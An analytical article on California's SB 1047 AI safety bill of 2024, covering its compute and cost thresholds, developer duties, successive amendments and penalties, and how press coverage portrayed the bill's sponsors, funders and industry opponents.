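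The sums were small compared with what the companies spent. OpenAI spent $380,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.13 million in 2024, according to *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*, by the Center for AI Policy. The center has an obvious interest in the comparison. A news article reposted by the forum user Espiritdescali gives figures from OpenSecrets, a group that compiles lobbying data. Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million in 2023, while the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, its Action Fund, spent $80,000. The companies' totals cover taxes, antitrust and everything else they lobby about, so the gap on AI alone was smaller, though the filings can't be used to calculate by how much. By then the Action Fund was also campaigning outside Washington, as one of three sponsors of the bill that Scott Wiener introduced in California that same month.

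## February to August 2024: what SB 1047 required and how it was amended

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between its introduction on 7 February 2024 and its final passage at the end of August, and BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists the versions by date. Checking a claim about the bill therefore requires knowing which version the speaker had read. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers of covered models to write and follow a safety plan, publish it with redactions, and hire an outside auditor to check their compliance. It did not require them to get permission to train or release a model, but it prohibited them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

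### Covered models and critical harms

Until 2027, a newly trained model would be a covered model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and that much computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer would estimate the cost. From 2027, a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would set the number of operations, but the dollar figure would change only with inflation.

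As far as anyone knew, no model at the time met both tests. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in June that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power set as the bill's threshold.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model became the developer of a new covered model only if the original was covered, the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and the computing power cost more than $10 million.

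The definition of critical harm covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A cyberattack counted only if it hit critical infrastructure and a model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it. Harm on the same scale (mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage) also counted if a model caused it while acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime such as reckless or intentional damage if a person did it. A final clause added other harms of comparable severity. In every case the model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

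### A developer's duties and the penalties

Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out tests for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, explain how the tests allowed for later changes to the model, and describe when the developer would shut the model down. Senior staff had to take responsibility for carrying out the protocol. The shutdown duty applied only to training runs and to copies the developer controlled.

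Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care in putting safeguards in place. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, roughly the care a sensible person would take in the same position. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could keep training and evaluating the model but could not sell it or give it away.

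Within 30 days of releasing a model, and every year after that, the developer had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. Starting in 2026, it also had to undergo an independent audit every year and publish a redacted version of each audit report. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

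The attorney general would enforce these duties in civil court and could seek damages and injunctions as well as penalties. A violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or imminently threatened public safety, could bring a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols for comparably powerful models.

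The bill's whistleblower provisions protected employees of covered developers who told the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner about any model that seemed to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even a model too small for the bill's other rules. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers counted as employees. The bill required companies that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model to identify the customer, ask what the job was for and be able to shut the job down. It also called for a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, though only if a later budget funded it.

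### Three developers

The two tests for a new model set the same threshold when $1 buys 10^18 operations. That price is convenient for worked examples, but it isn't an estimate of what anyone paid.

A start-up that spent $5 million training a model would get 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the threshold, so it would not need a protocol, an audit or a statement to the attorney general. If computing power became twenty times cheaper, $5 million would buy the full 10^26 operations, but the start-up would still be exempt because its spending would be $95 million below the cost test.

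A firm that spends $12 million fine-tuning an open model has no duties under the bill if the model isn't covered, and no open model was known to be covered in 2024. If the model is covered, the firm's spending exceeds the cost threshold but buys only 1.2 × 10^25 operations, well below the 3 × 10^25 also needed. The firm still isn't a developer, and the laboratory that trained the original model remains answerable for the tuned version. But if the price fell to 40 cents per 10^18 operations, $12 million would buy exactly 3 × 10^25 operations, and the firm would take on every duty that a large laboratory had. Its maximum penalty for a first violation would be $1.2 million if only the tuning counts as training, but the bill's wording is unclear on this.

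At $1 per 10^18 operations, a laboratory training a $200 million model uses 2 × 10^26 operations and passes both tests, so it must meet every requirement in the previous section. If it broke the rules and someone was hurt as a result, it could pay up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for another, in addition to any damages. If it skipped its audit and no harm followed, the attorney general could ask a court to order one but could not collect a civil penalty.

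### How the February bill differed

The original bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required developers to assess a model before training it. If a developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, meaning an ability to help cause one of the harms listed in the bill, it could certify this under penalty of perjury and skip most other duties. Otherwise, it had to adopt safeguards and report every year to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

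| | February 2024 | Final version, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance; no cost test | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
| Fine-tuned models | No point at which responsibility passed to the tuner | New developer at 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Oversight | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board to approve its rules |
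| False certification | Perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Fines before any harm | Possible | Only for an imminent threat to public safety |
| Injunctions before any harm | Only for an imminent threat to public safety | Ordinary California rules |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026 |
| Safety protocol | Copy to the Division | Redacted copy to the public |

By April the California Legislature had renamed the safety determination a "limited duty exemption". The California Chamber of Commerce called it a catch-22, because a developer had to test a model to qualify but could not test one that didn't exist yet. The Assembly committee's staff accepted much of this criticism, called the arrangement confusing and abolished the exemption in June. The Chamber overstated its case when it said the arrangement prevented companies from training frontier models "altogether",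 because a developer without the exemption could still train a model under safeguards.

The Frontier Model Division would have had more influence than its defenders usually acknowledged, though it could not prosecute anyone. It would have reviewed certifications, charged fees, accredited auditors and advised the attorney general. Under the February text, developers without a safety determination also had to "implement all covered guidance", which included any applicable guidance the Division issued. Covered guidance also included safety standards "generally recognized by relevant experts in academia or the nonprofit sector". Critics who thought a few funders had too much say over AI policy could reasonably have cited that clause, because those funders paid for many of the nonprofit experts. The clause was gone by June, and the final bill only required developers to "consider" guidance from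 government bodies and reputable standard-setting organisations.

The June version moved closer to licensing in one respect. Starting in 2028, the committee's amendments would have required a company to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. The committee's staff wrote that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime", and no official would have approved models. But a company that couldn't release its product without the certificate might reasonably have seen little difference. The final bill kept the audits but dropped the certificate requirement.

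The main issue in August was whether the state could sue developers before any harm had occurred. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Anthropic, in a letter of 23 July, had asked for the bill to focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes instead of enforcing rules beforehand. Under the February text, the attorney general had to sue on reasonable cause to believe that someone was breaking the law, and a court could fine a developer up to 10 per cent of its development costs, excluding labour, even if nobody had been harmed. The August amendments limited those fines to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

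Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), the most detailed defence of the bill against its critics, overstates this change. It says the attorney general could sue only once critical harm "is imminent or has already occurred". In fact, a violation that damaged any property could bring a fine. The attorney general could also still seek injunctions, as MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* correctly noted, and these no longer depended on harm. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant injunctions only against a threat of irreparable injury, so the practical difference may be small.

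### Prison, start-ups and science fiction

The claim that developers would go to jail had some basis until August. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a page by the technology trade association Chamber of Progress, noted that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. But it misstated what developers would have to swear, saying they had to affirm that a model "does not have a hazardous capability and will not come close" to having one. The bill as it stood that June required them only to "provide reasonable assurance" of this, a phrase the page omitted.

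The start-up accelerator Y Combinator went further and promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Perjury requires knowingly stating something false, so an honest failure to foresee misuse would not qualify. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the March version also protected a developer who made a good-faith mistake, provided that it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied. Brookings mentions a more careful worry, that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the perjury provision. According to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), after the August amendments a false statement to the authorities could bring only civil penalties under the bill.

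Even *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a hostile commentary in From the New World, accepted that the threat of jail had gone, but it complained that the bill would still fine researchers enough "to bankrupt any individual or small company". The bill covered only developers who spent at least $10 million on computing power, and the fines were a percentage of that spending. Damages had no such limit, but they too could fall only on developers the bill covered.

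Of the critics' objections to the February text, the one about start-ups was the best founded. The text covered any model that performed about as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, regardless of cost. As training methods improved, a $5 million model might well have reached that level. A start-up with such a model could have taken an easier route by relying on the safety determination for a stronger model, but it would still have had to file a certification. The bill included the $100 million test by early June, and after that it was wrong to claim that ordinary start-ups would have to comply.

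Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings treats this as a misreading, but the firm was right that the rule for fine-tuned models had no dollar threshold until August. Before then, however, the rule had a threshold in operations, which would have cost a company $30 million to reach at $1 per 10^18 operations.

SB 1047 could also have hurt start-ups that had no duties under it. Many start-ups build their products on large models that others have released, and they would have had less to build on if the bill had made laboratories more reluctant to release such models. Brookings' reply that the bill "targets only the largest developers" doesn't address this concern, which depends on how the bill would have treated open models.

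People who wanted more regulation, as well as those who wanted less, criticized the bill as science fiction. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* described it as an attempt to stop "Terminator 2 from coming true". Most of the harms listed in the bill could happen without a rogue machine, but the clause on limited human oversight does cover models acting on their own. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called this "automated crime". Neither the February text nor the final text contains the word "extinction". But Assembly staff made the bill look more like science fiction by illustrating one loophole with an autonomous robot stabbing people.

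Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made a better version of the objection, writing that there was "little evidentiary basis for the bill". The Assembly staff thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, could cause a critical harm. To justify acting anyway, they cited the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which argued that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm. People can reasonably disagree about how much evidence a legislature needs before it requires safety plans.

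### Open models, modified copies and vague standards

No version of the bill banned open models as such. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, said the shutdown requirement would kill them, because a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. In June, the Assembly staff had assured the open-source community that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". But the staff's definition of a full shutdown included stopping "a covered model" and didn't specify who controlled it, so Li's reading was possible. The August amendments ruled out that reading by limiting the requirement to models the developer controlled.

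The ban on releasing dangerous models was a more serious obstacle for open developers. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can rely on safeguards such as refusing questions about weapons, but users can remove those safeguards from an open model. Brookings reports that determined people could strip them from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If only safeguards stopped a future model from helping someone make a biological weapon, its developer could probably sell access to it but not publish its weights. Supporters saw this as the purpose of the rule, while a critic who thinks wide access to models makes everyone safer would see it as a real loss. Brookings adds that existing negligence law might already lead to the same result.

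Critics also had a point about liability for modified copies. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, in a comment that Chamber of Progress reprints, said open developers would take on "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training". Early versions of the bill came close to that, because responsibility never passed to the person who modified the model. The June amendments limited the original developer's responsibility to copies modified with less than 3 × 10^25 operations of further training, but the Assembly staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much training. They compared the roughly 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that such models read) used to train GPT-4, a figure from leaked specifications that they did not fully trust, with the roughly 200,000 after which OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning began to change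 a model's behaviour. That is one part in 65 million, whereas the bill left the original developer responsible for tuning that used nearly a third of the computing power needed to train the smallest covered model.

The August version reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Developers now had to take reasonable care instead of giving reasonable assurance, and they were responsible only for harms that their models had caused or materially enabled. Read literally, the definition of a "covered model derivative", with its new $10 million floor, leaves out any copy fine-tuned for less than that, which would include one whose safeguards were removed for $2.50. The drafters may not have intended this. The original developer would still have had to plan for such changes, because its protocol had to deal with later modifications, but it is unclear how a court would have divided the blame.

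Several of the bill's central terms were vague, and it never defined "unreasonable risk" or "materially enable". Brookings notes that reasonable care has hundreds of years of legal precedent behind it, but none of those precedents concerned the training of a frontier model. A court comparing one company's protocol with those for comparably powerful models might have had only two or three others to examine.

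The Government Operations Agency was supposed to supply more detail in safety guidance and rules for auditors, but it would have had until 1 January 2027 to issue them. Audits and civil penalties would both have started a year earlier, on 1 January 2026. For up to a year, a laboratory with a $200 million model might have had to pass an audit before the state had explained how to conduct one.

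## May to September 2024: how coverage of SB 1047 described its backers

Three outside groups sponsored SB 1047, but critics of the bill mostly discussed one, the Center for AI Safety. They used its funding and beliefs to explain what the bill was for. Supporters argued in much the same way about the companies and investors who opposed the bill, and some supporters left the Center for AI Safety out of their accounts.

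### The three sponsors

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsors are outside groups that help write and promote it. The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, after finishing a doctorate at Berkeley. As TIME reported, CAIS published the May 2023 statement that named extinction as a risk from AI, and critics of the bill often cited it.

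Open Philanthropy gave CAIS about $12.5 million in four grants, somewhat more than the press reported. *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (Open Philanthropy, 2022) records $5,160,000 in November 2022. *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (Good Ventures, 2023) lists $1,433,000 in February 2023 for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes, and *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (Good Ventures, 2023) lists $4,025,729 in April. A Financial Times report by Hannah Murphy and Tabby Kinder, reposted in *AI "Kill Switch" Bill Advancing In Calif* (Low, 2024), put the total for 2022 and 2023 at about $9 million, roughly the sum of the two general support grants.

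The fourth grant, $1,866,559 in October 2023, fits less well with the idea of a funder directing a campaign. Open Philanthropy (2023) called it an "exit grant" that would cover about a year of running costs. Its money was still supporting CAIS during most of the fight over SB 1047, but four months before Wiener introduced the bill, the funder had apparently arranged to end its general support. The grants went to the charity rather than to its lobbying arm, the Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, but this distinction probably matters little because the two worked so closely together.

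Encode Justice, the second sponsor, is a youth organisation founded by Sneha Revanur that campaigns on many harms from AI. The third, Economic Security California Action, came from progressive economic policy, and "billionaire-backed doomers" describes it badly. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill and wrote as an ally of CAIS, joked that this group "isn't part of our conspiracy" and credited it with the idea for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The group's statement on the veto, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), put the loss of CalCompute alongside that of the safety rules.

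Metz and Cecilia Kang reported in the New York Times (*A California Bill to Regulate A.I. Causes Alarm in Silicon Valley*, 2024) that Wiener took the idea for the bill from "A.I. salons", discussion evenings in San Francisco. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's policy counsel, said on a podcast that Wiener had already announced that he intended to legislate when he asked the sponsors to help work out the details.

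Two articles on Pirate Wires, a technology and politics site, nevertheless claimed that CAIS had effectively written the bill. The first, by Brandon Gorrell and dated 19 July (Pirate Wires 2024), also quoted Calvin's answer that the sponsors "provided technical advising" while Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Calvin had reason to play down the group's role, and CAIS probably supplied much of the technical content of the February text. But several others contributed to the bill that passed. Besides CalCompute, it contained whistleblower protections that an Assembly committee had expanded in June. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* traced them partly to an open letter from AI company employees. The August changes to enforcement were a response to a letter from Anthropic.

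### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Gorrell's main charge was that Hendrycks could make money from the bill. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling AI safety tools. It launched publicly on 16 July, two weeks after he testified for SB 1047 before a legislative committee. Gorrell argued that the bill, which required outside audits, would create a market for Gray Swan's products.

Hendrycks replied that the audits would resemble those of an accounting firm like PwC, checking whether a developer had done what it said, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. Gorrell thought this was irrelevant because a developer would still need test results to show an accounting firm, and Gray Swan's tool Shade could produce them. If such tools became the accepted way to show that a model was safe, Gray Swan would also gain influence over the standard.

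The first part of this argument is sound, because a law that makes companies document their safety tests gives them a reason to buy testing tools, and someone who owns part of a company selling those tools should disclose it before testifying. It is less clear how much Gray Swan would have profited. No known model met the bill's thresholds in 2024, and the few laboratories near them already ran their own tests, so the company would have had a handful of potential customers who might not have needed it. Gorrell's idea that Gray Swan could end up setting standards for the industry depends on several further developments in the company's favor.

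On 25 July, six days after the article, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company also said it took no position on SB 1047 and would never become an auditing company.

Giving up the stake dealt with the conflict of interest from then on, but it had no bearing on whether outside audits were a good idea. The audit requirement stayed in the bill, and any reasons for thinking it useless on 19 July still applied a week later.

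Sympathetic writers could also get the episode wrong. Astral Codex Ten first wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in AI company equity to avoid the charge. According to a footnote added later, his Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million was equity that Hendrycks says he turned down from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He advised xAI for $1 a year. That November he took a similar post at the data company Scale AI for $12 a year, again without equity, as Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*.

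### Ten pieces compared

Gorrell's article was one of the more careful hostile pieces. *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, devoted most of its detail to a different proposal, a draft federal bill from the Center for AI Policy. That draft would have required permits to develop some AI systems and let an official shut down the frontier industry for six months. The article called SB 1047's language "milder" but said its effect could be "similarly authoritarian". A reader could easily come away thinking that both bills required permits.

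Brian Chau attacked the bill repeatedly in his newsletter, From the New World. An article published there after the Senate vote in May called CAIS an "extremist organization" and "SBF-funded" (SBF is Sam Bankman-Fried). In August Pirate Wires published a second attack, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, in which the policy writer Dean W. Ball wrote that "doomers" from a "parallel universe" had captured Wiener's attention because they were the only ones who showed up.

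News reporters used milder words. Fortune's July report, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), linked CAIS through Open Philanthropy to the "controversial" effective altruism movement and quoted Garry Tan, head of Y Combinator, who had dismissed a list of the bill's supporters with "EA just doing EA things". *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (The Markup and the Los Angeles Times, 2024) did not mention effective altruism. A sympathetic article in The Nation, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), presented the fight as one between capital and the public.

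The table shows how these pieces differed in describing the bill's backers. It covers only a selection of the coverage, so it cannot show how common each description was.

| Piece | Words for the backers | Backers' funders named | Opponents' AI interests named | Weak point on the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | "Doomsayers", "radical E.A. faction" | Bankman-Fried | None | Says developers must prove a model could never do harm |
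| From the New World, before the August amendments | "Extremist organization" | Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz | None | Says developers would be jailed for failing to predict misuse |
| Gorrell, Pirate Wires | "Closely associated with Effective Altruism" | Open Philanthropy | None | Corrected a claim about who would pick auditors |
| Ball, Pirate Wires | "Doomers" | Open Philanthropy | None | Omits the $100 million threshold |
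| Financial Times, reposted by Low | "Close ties to the effective altruism movement" | Open Philanthropy | Andrew Ng's seat on Amazon's board | Says developers must "guarantee" safety |
| Goldman, Fortune, July | Tied to a "controversial" movement | Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn | None | Repeats a wrong claim by Wiener about lawsuits |
| The Markup | "Nonprofit" (Encode Justice) | None | Ion Stoica's company, Databricks | Says cost "or" computing power, where the bill required both |
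| Los Angeles Times, August | "Tech players" | None | None, apart from Meta's own products | Says plans for a new state body were dropped |
| Lovely, The Nation | "Civil society groups, workers" | None | Andreessen Horowitz's stakes; Fei-Fei Li's start-up | Calls Li's reading of the shutdown rule unsupported |
| Astral Codex Ten | "Our side" | None | Ron Conway's investments; Li's start-up | Sums up the bill as being about existential catastrophe |

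The hostile pieces contain the largest errors. Reason wrote that the planned Frontier Model Division could block a research proposal "entirely", but stopping a developer would have required a lawsuit by the attorney general. The magazine also called Wiener a "state Rep.", though he is a senator.

Chau's claim about jail overstated the bill's perjury rule in the same way as Y Combinator's did. He did have a source for expecting some extra imprisonment, a Senate committee's estimate that counties might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on it.

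Gorrell's article originally said that the Frontier Model Division would designate the outside auditors, and an editor's note withdrew this. Yet the Division was going to accredit auditors. The original sentence was wrong if it meant that the state would choose each company's auditor, but the corrected article does not indicate that the state would have had any say over the auditors.

News outlets also printed supporters' mistakes. In July, Wiener told opponents that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". Fortune printed this without comment, although the bill then allowed the state to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic's letter of 23 July asked legislators to change that. In The Nation, Lovely said that Li's warning about the shutdown rule was unsupported, although the bill's wording allowed her reading until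 the August amendments.

Two publications disagreed about those amendments, and both were partly wrong. The Los Angeles Times reported that a planned new government entity was "no longer in the works". From the New World replied, in effect, that the Frontier Model Division had gone "in name only" and was now the Board of Frontier Models. The Division did go, but the board remained, and a reader worried about unelected regulators would have wanted to know that.

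Religious language was rarer than in Politico's reports from Washington the previous winter. None of the four hostile pieces calls the backers a cult. Their main accusations are political ones, that the backers are extreme, authoritarian or hungry for power. "Doomer" still suggests that belief in catastrophe is a personality defect, but unlike religious language, it doesn't imply that people obey a doctrine or a leader.

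Ball's description of the movement changed markedly within about two months. In August he called it "structurally power-seeking", a phrase he took from an OpenAI employee's forum post. After the veto, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he called AI safety advocates generally "pro-science, techno-optimist" and said he hoped to work with them. He may have held both views all along, but the August article included only the first.

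### Whether reporters examined the opponents' money as closely

In The Nation, Lovely quoted Revanur and Economic Security's director, Teri Olle, but never mentioned Open Philanthropy or CAIS, although CAIS was the sponsor most involved in the bill's technical content. Someone who read only that article would not have known that Moskovitz's money was involved. None of the four hostile pieces named the two sponsors other than CAIS, so Pirate Wires readers with no other source would not have known that a progressive economic group was involved.

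Lovely did examine the opponents' interests closely. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) presented itself as the defender of "little tech". *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) defined this as start-ups, as opposed to big incumbents, and called bad government policy the main threat to start-ups. Lovely pointed out that a16z had invested in OpenAI and Facebook, so it also had interests in the incumbents. The firm had recently backed a start-up founded by Fei-Fei Li, whose article against the bill appeared in Fortune without mentioning the investment.

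Several mainstream reports identified Li only as a Stanford professor or a former Google executive. The New York Times report, as the NZ Herald reprinted it, mentioned CAIS's ties to effective altruism but not Li's company. Goldman's July report in Fortune named Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, but described a16z as a venture capital firm without saying which AI companies it partly owned. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) likewise reported that CAIS had received millions from Moskovitz and that a16z was in talks with Wiener, but did not mention a16z's investments.

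Some articles did report ties to the AI industry. The Financial Times noted that Andrew Ng, one of the bill's fiercest critics, sat on Amazon's board, and that Wiener had taken donations from Ron Conway, an investor in AI start-ups. By the day of the veto, Fortune (2024) had reported that Li's company, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

A reporter could defend some of this unevenness. Readers already know that Meta sells technology, and most can infer from "venture capital firm" that money is at stake. They can't tell from the name "Center for AI Safety" who funds it, so a sentence on its funding adds more. That defence doesn't work for Li, because her academic title suggested she was independent. Even if she was right about open models, she should have told readers about the company.

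The opponents also had more money. Gazetteer SF reports that a16z raised over $7 billion to invest in 2024 and spent about $89 million on contributions to political groups. About $67 million of that went to a group promoting cryptocurrency, so the total is a poor measure of spending on SB 1047. The remaining $22 million or so is still more than all of Open Philanthropy's grants to CAIS, which also paid for research and teaching. The Action Fund had spent roughly $30,000 on lobbying in 2024 by early June, according to the Financial Times.

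Y Combinator, which trains start-ups and takes a share in them, had its own lobbying operation. In May, Axios (2024) reported that Y Combinator and a16z were making more visits to congressional offices. More than 130 founders signed Y Combinator's letter against the bill. Bloomberg Law's *Y Combinator’s Lowe Fights for `Little Tech’ After Google Battle* (2024), published a month after the veto, credits its head of policy, Luther Lowe, with organising a "California pressure campaign". Nothing about the campaign was improper, and a start-up that cannot afford a lobbyist has good reason to share one. But it was an organised effort by people with money, which is also what critics found suspicious about CAIS.

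After the veto, supporters of the bill made the billionaire charge too. Transformer ran the headline *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, and Olle told the Los Angeles Times, for *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), that the bill failed because of a "deep pocketed tech industry" protecting its profits. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) said the industry's arguments were cover, because companies don't want to be liable, cannot say so, and "make other arguments instead". Some companies may well have reasoned like that, but the claim doesn't refute an argument about open models, just as Chau's remarks about doomers don't refute an argument for safety tests.

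Lovely, who wrote both magazine articles, is an effective altruist, according to a footnote in Astral Codex Ten. The author's note in The Nation doesn't mention this. Being an effective altruist is different from having a stake in a company, and Lovely gained nothing financially from the bill. But an article that criticizes Fortune for leaving out Li's affiliation would have been stronger if it had disclosed his.

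### When a backer's motive bears on a clause

Chau gave the shortest version of the argument that the bill's purpose followed from its backers' beliefs. He wrote that CAIS believes AI research is likely to lead to human extinction and that "consequently, the bill is designed to harm AI research itself".

The bill's text gives little support to the claim that its backers wanted to stop AI research. The final version would have let developers keep training and testing even models too dangerous to release, and CalCompute would have helped researchers train more. A later article in From the New World said that the bill's backers had shifted from talking about extinction to talking about bioterrorism once the debate began. Their emphasis may have changed, but the bill's list of harms included biological weapons from the start.

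Chau made a better point about what might come next. He quoted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which openly wants to shut down frontier AI development, as saying that many people at other groups privately agree with it but "say the watered-down version" in public. The institute's claim about other people's private opinions is weak evidence. But if it is true, there is reason to expect those groups to seek a stricter law later, and a legislator might sensibly consider that before giving them a first victory.

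People also supported the bill without sharing the belief, which weakens the case that its backers were a sect. Calvin, a lobbyist for the bill, told KQED that nobody had to find "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible to back it, since a model might help hackers attack infrastructure. Ball later noted that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union, some of whom dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. He thought they simply disliked AI.

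Some clauses, such as a duty to report a dangerous incident within 72 hours, cost the same to follow and reveal the same information whether a doomer or an insurance company proposed them. Readers can judge such a clause from its text, and the proposer's motive is at most a reason to read it more carefully.

The backers' motives matter more when a clause leaves decisions to somebody else. Reason predicted that "E.A.-influenced AI doomers" would staff the Frontier Model Division. Ball similarly thought that gatekeeping jobs often go to the people who draft a law. The worry is reasonable, because few people outside the companies knew how to test frontier models, and an agency short of experts might well have hired from groups that Open Philanthropy had funded, as offices in Washington did. But the governor oversees the Government Operations Agency, which took over most of the Division's role.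 The governor in 2024 was Newsom, who vetoed the bill, and nobody in these articles showed that he would have filled the posts with effective altruists.

The bill's text also limited the damage a zealous official could have done. Ball reported that CAIS had earlier proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of SB 1047's threshold. From 2027 the agency could have changed the bill's threshold. If an official who shared CAIS's view had cut it to 10^23, a model trained with that many operations would have cost $100,000, at the price of $1 per 10^18 operations used in the earlier examples. It would still have been exempt, because the agency could not lower the $100 million cost test. The official's beliefs would have mattered much more for the safety guidance, where the bill set fewer limits.

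Daniel Jeffries, head of the AI start-up Kentaurus AI, made the objection to delegated power without mentioning anyone's beliefs. He told Fortune that nobody wants "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim". This version is stronger than Reason's because it applies no matter who sits on the board.

Vague duties raise a similar problem, though the large AI companies were better placed to exploit them than the bill's backers were. Courts would have judged a developer's care partly by other companies' safety protocols, and the large companies write those. The February clause on standards from experts in the "nonprofit sector" gave Open Philanthropy's grantees more opportunity, but none of the four hostile pieces mentions it. The two Pirate Wires articles appeared after legislators had removed the clause, but they covered the bill's origins and could have cited it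 as better evidence than anything they printed about beliefs.

Motive also matters when a lawmaker has to take a claim on trust. A senator cannot check how soon a model might help someone make a pathogen, so Luke Kemp's point about funders selecting for ideas they like is relevant. The same caution applies to an investor's forecast that start-ups will leave the state. But anyone can check a claim about the bill's text. When a16z said that developers would have to certify that their models "cannot be used to cause harm", Lovely quoted the bill's statement that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty", which settled the matter regardless of a16z's investments.

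Ball also tried to explain Wiener's views on AI by pointing to housing grants. Open Philanthropy had given around $5 million to groups that want more homes built, including $500,000 to California YIMBY, which sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills in 2021. Given this long relationship, Ball wrote, it was "not surprising" that Wiener agreed with effective altruists about AI. The grants show that Wiener and the funder had allies in common. But Wiener had championed housing since at least 2018, and his existing agreement with the funder on that issue does little to prove that it could change his mind on another. Ball gave no example of Wiener changing a position after a grant.

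### What the companies' positions say about regulatory capture

Goldman's July report described a fear of regulatory capture by big developers such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta. If those companies had expected SB 1047 to protect them, they should have supported it, or at least kept quiet.

Google told lawmakers that SB 1047 would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta wrote that it would deter innovation. OpenAI took no public position until August, when it opposed the bill, saying that serious AI risks were a matter for the federal government. Wiener replied that the company had not criticized any specific provision, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. Microsoft was officially neutral, though one of its lobbyists told Lovely that it preferred a national law.

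Some outlets still described the bill as regulatory capture. NewsBusters' *California’s Gavin Newsom Makes SHOCK Decision on Google-Favoring AI Bill* (2024) argued that liability for open models would push the industry towards closed ones like Google's. Google opposed the bill, which doesn't refute this argument but makes a plot by Google very unlikely.

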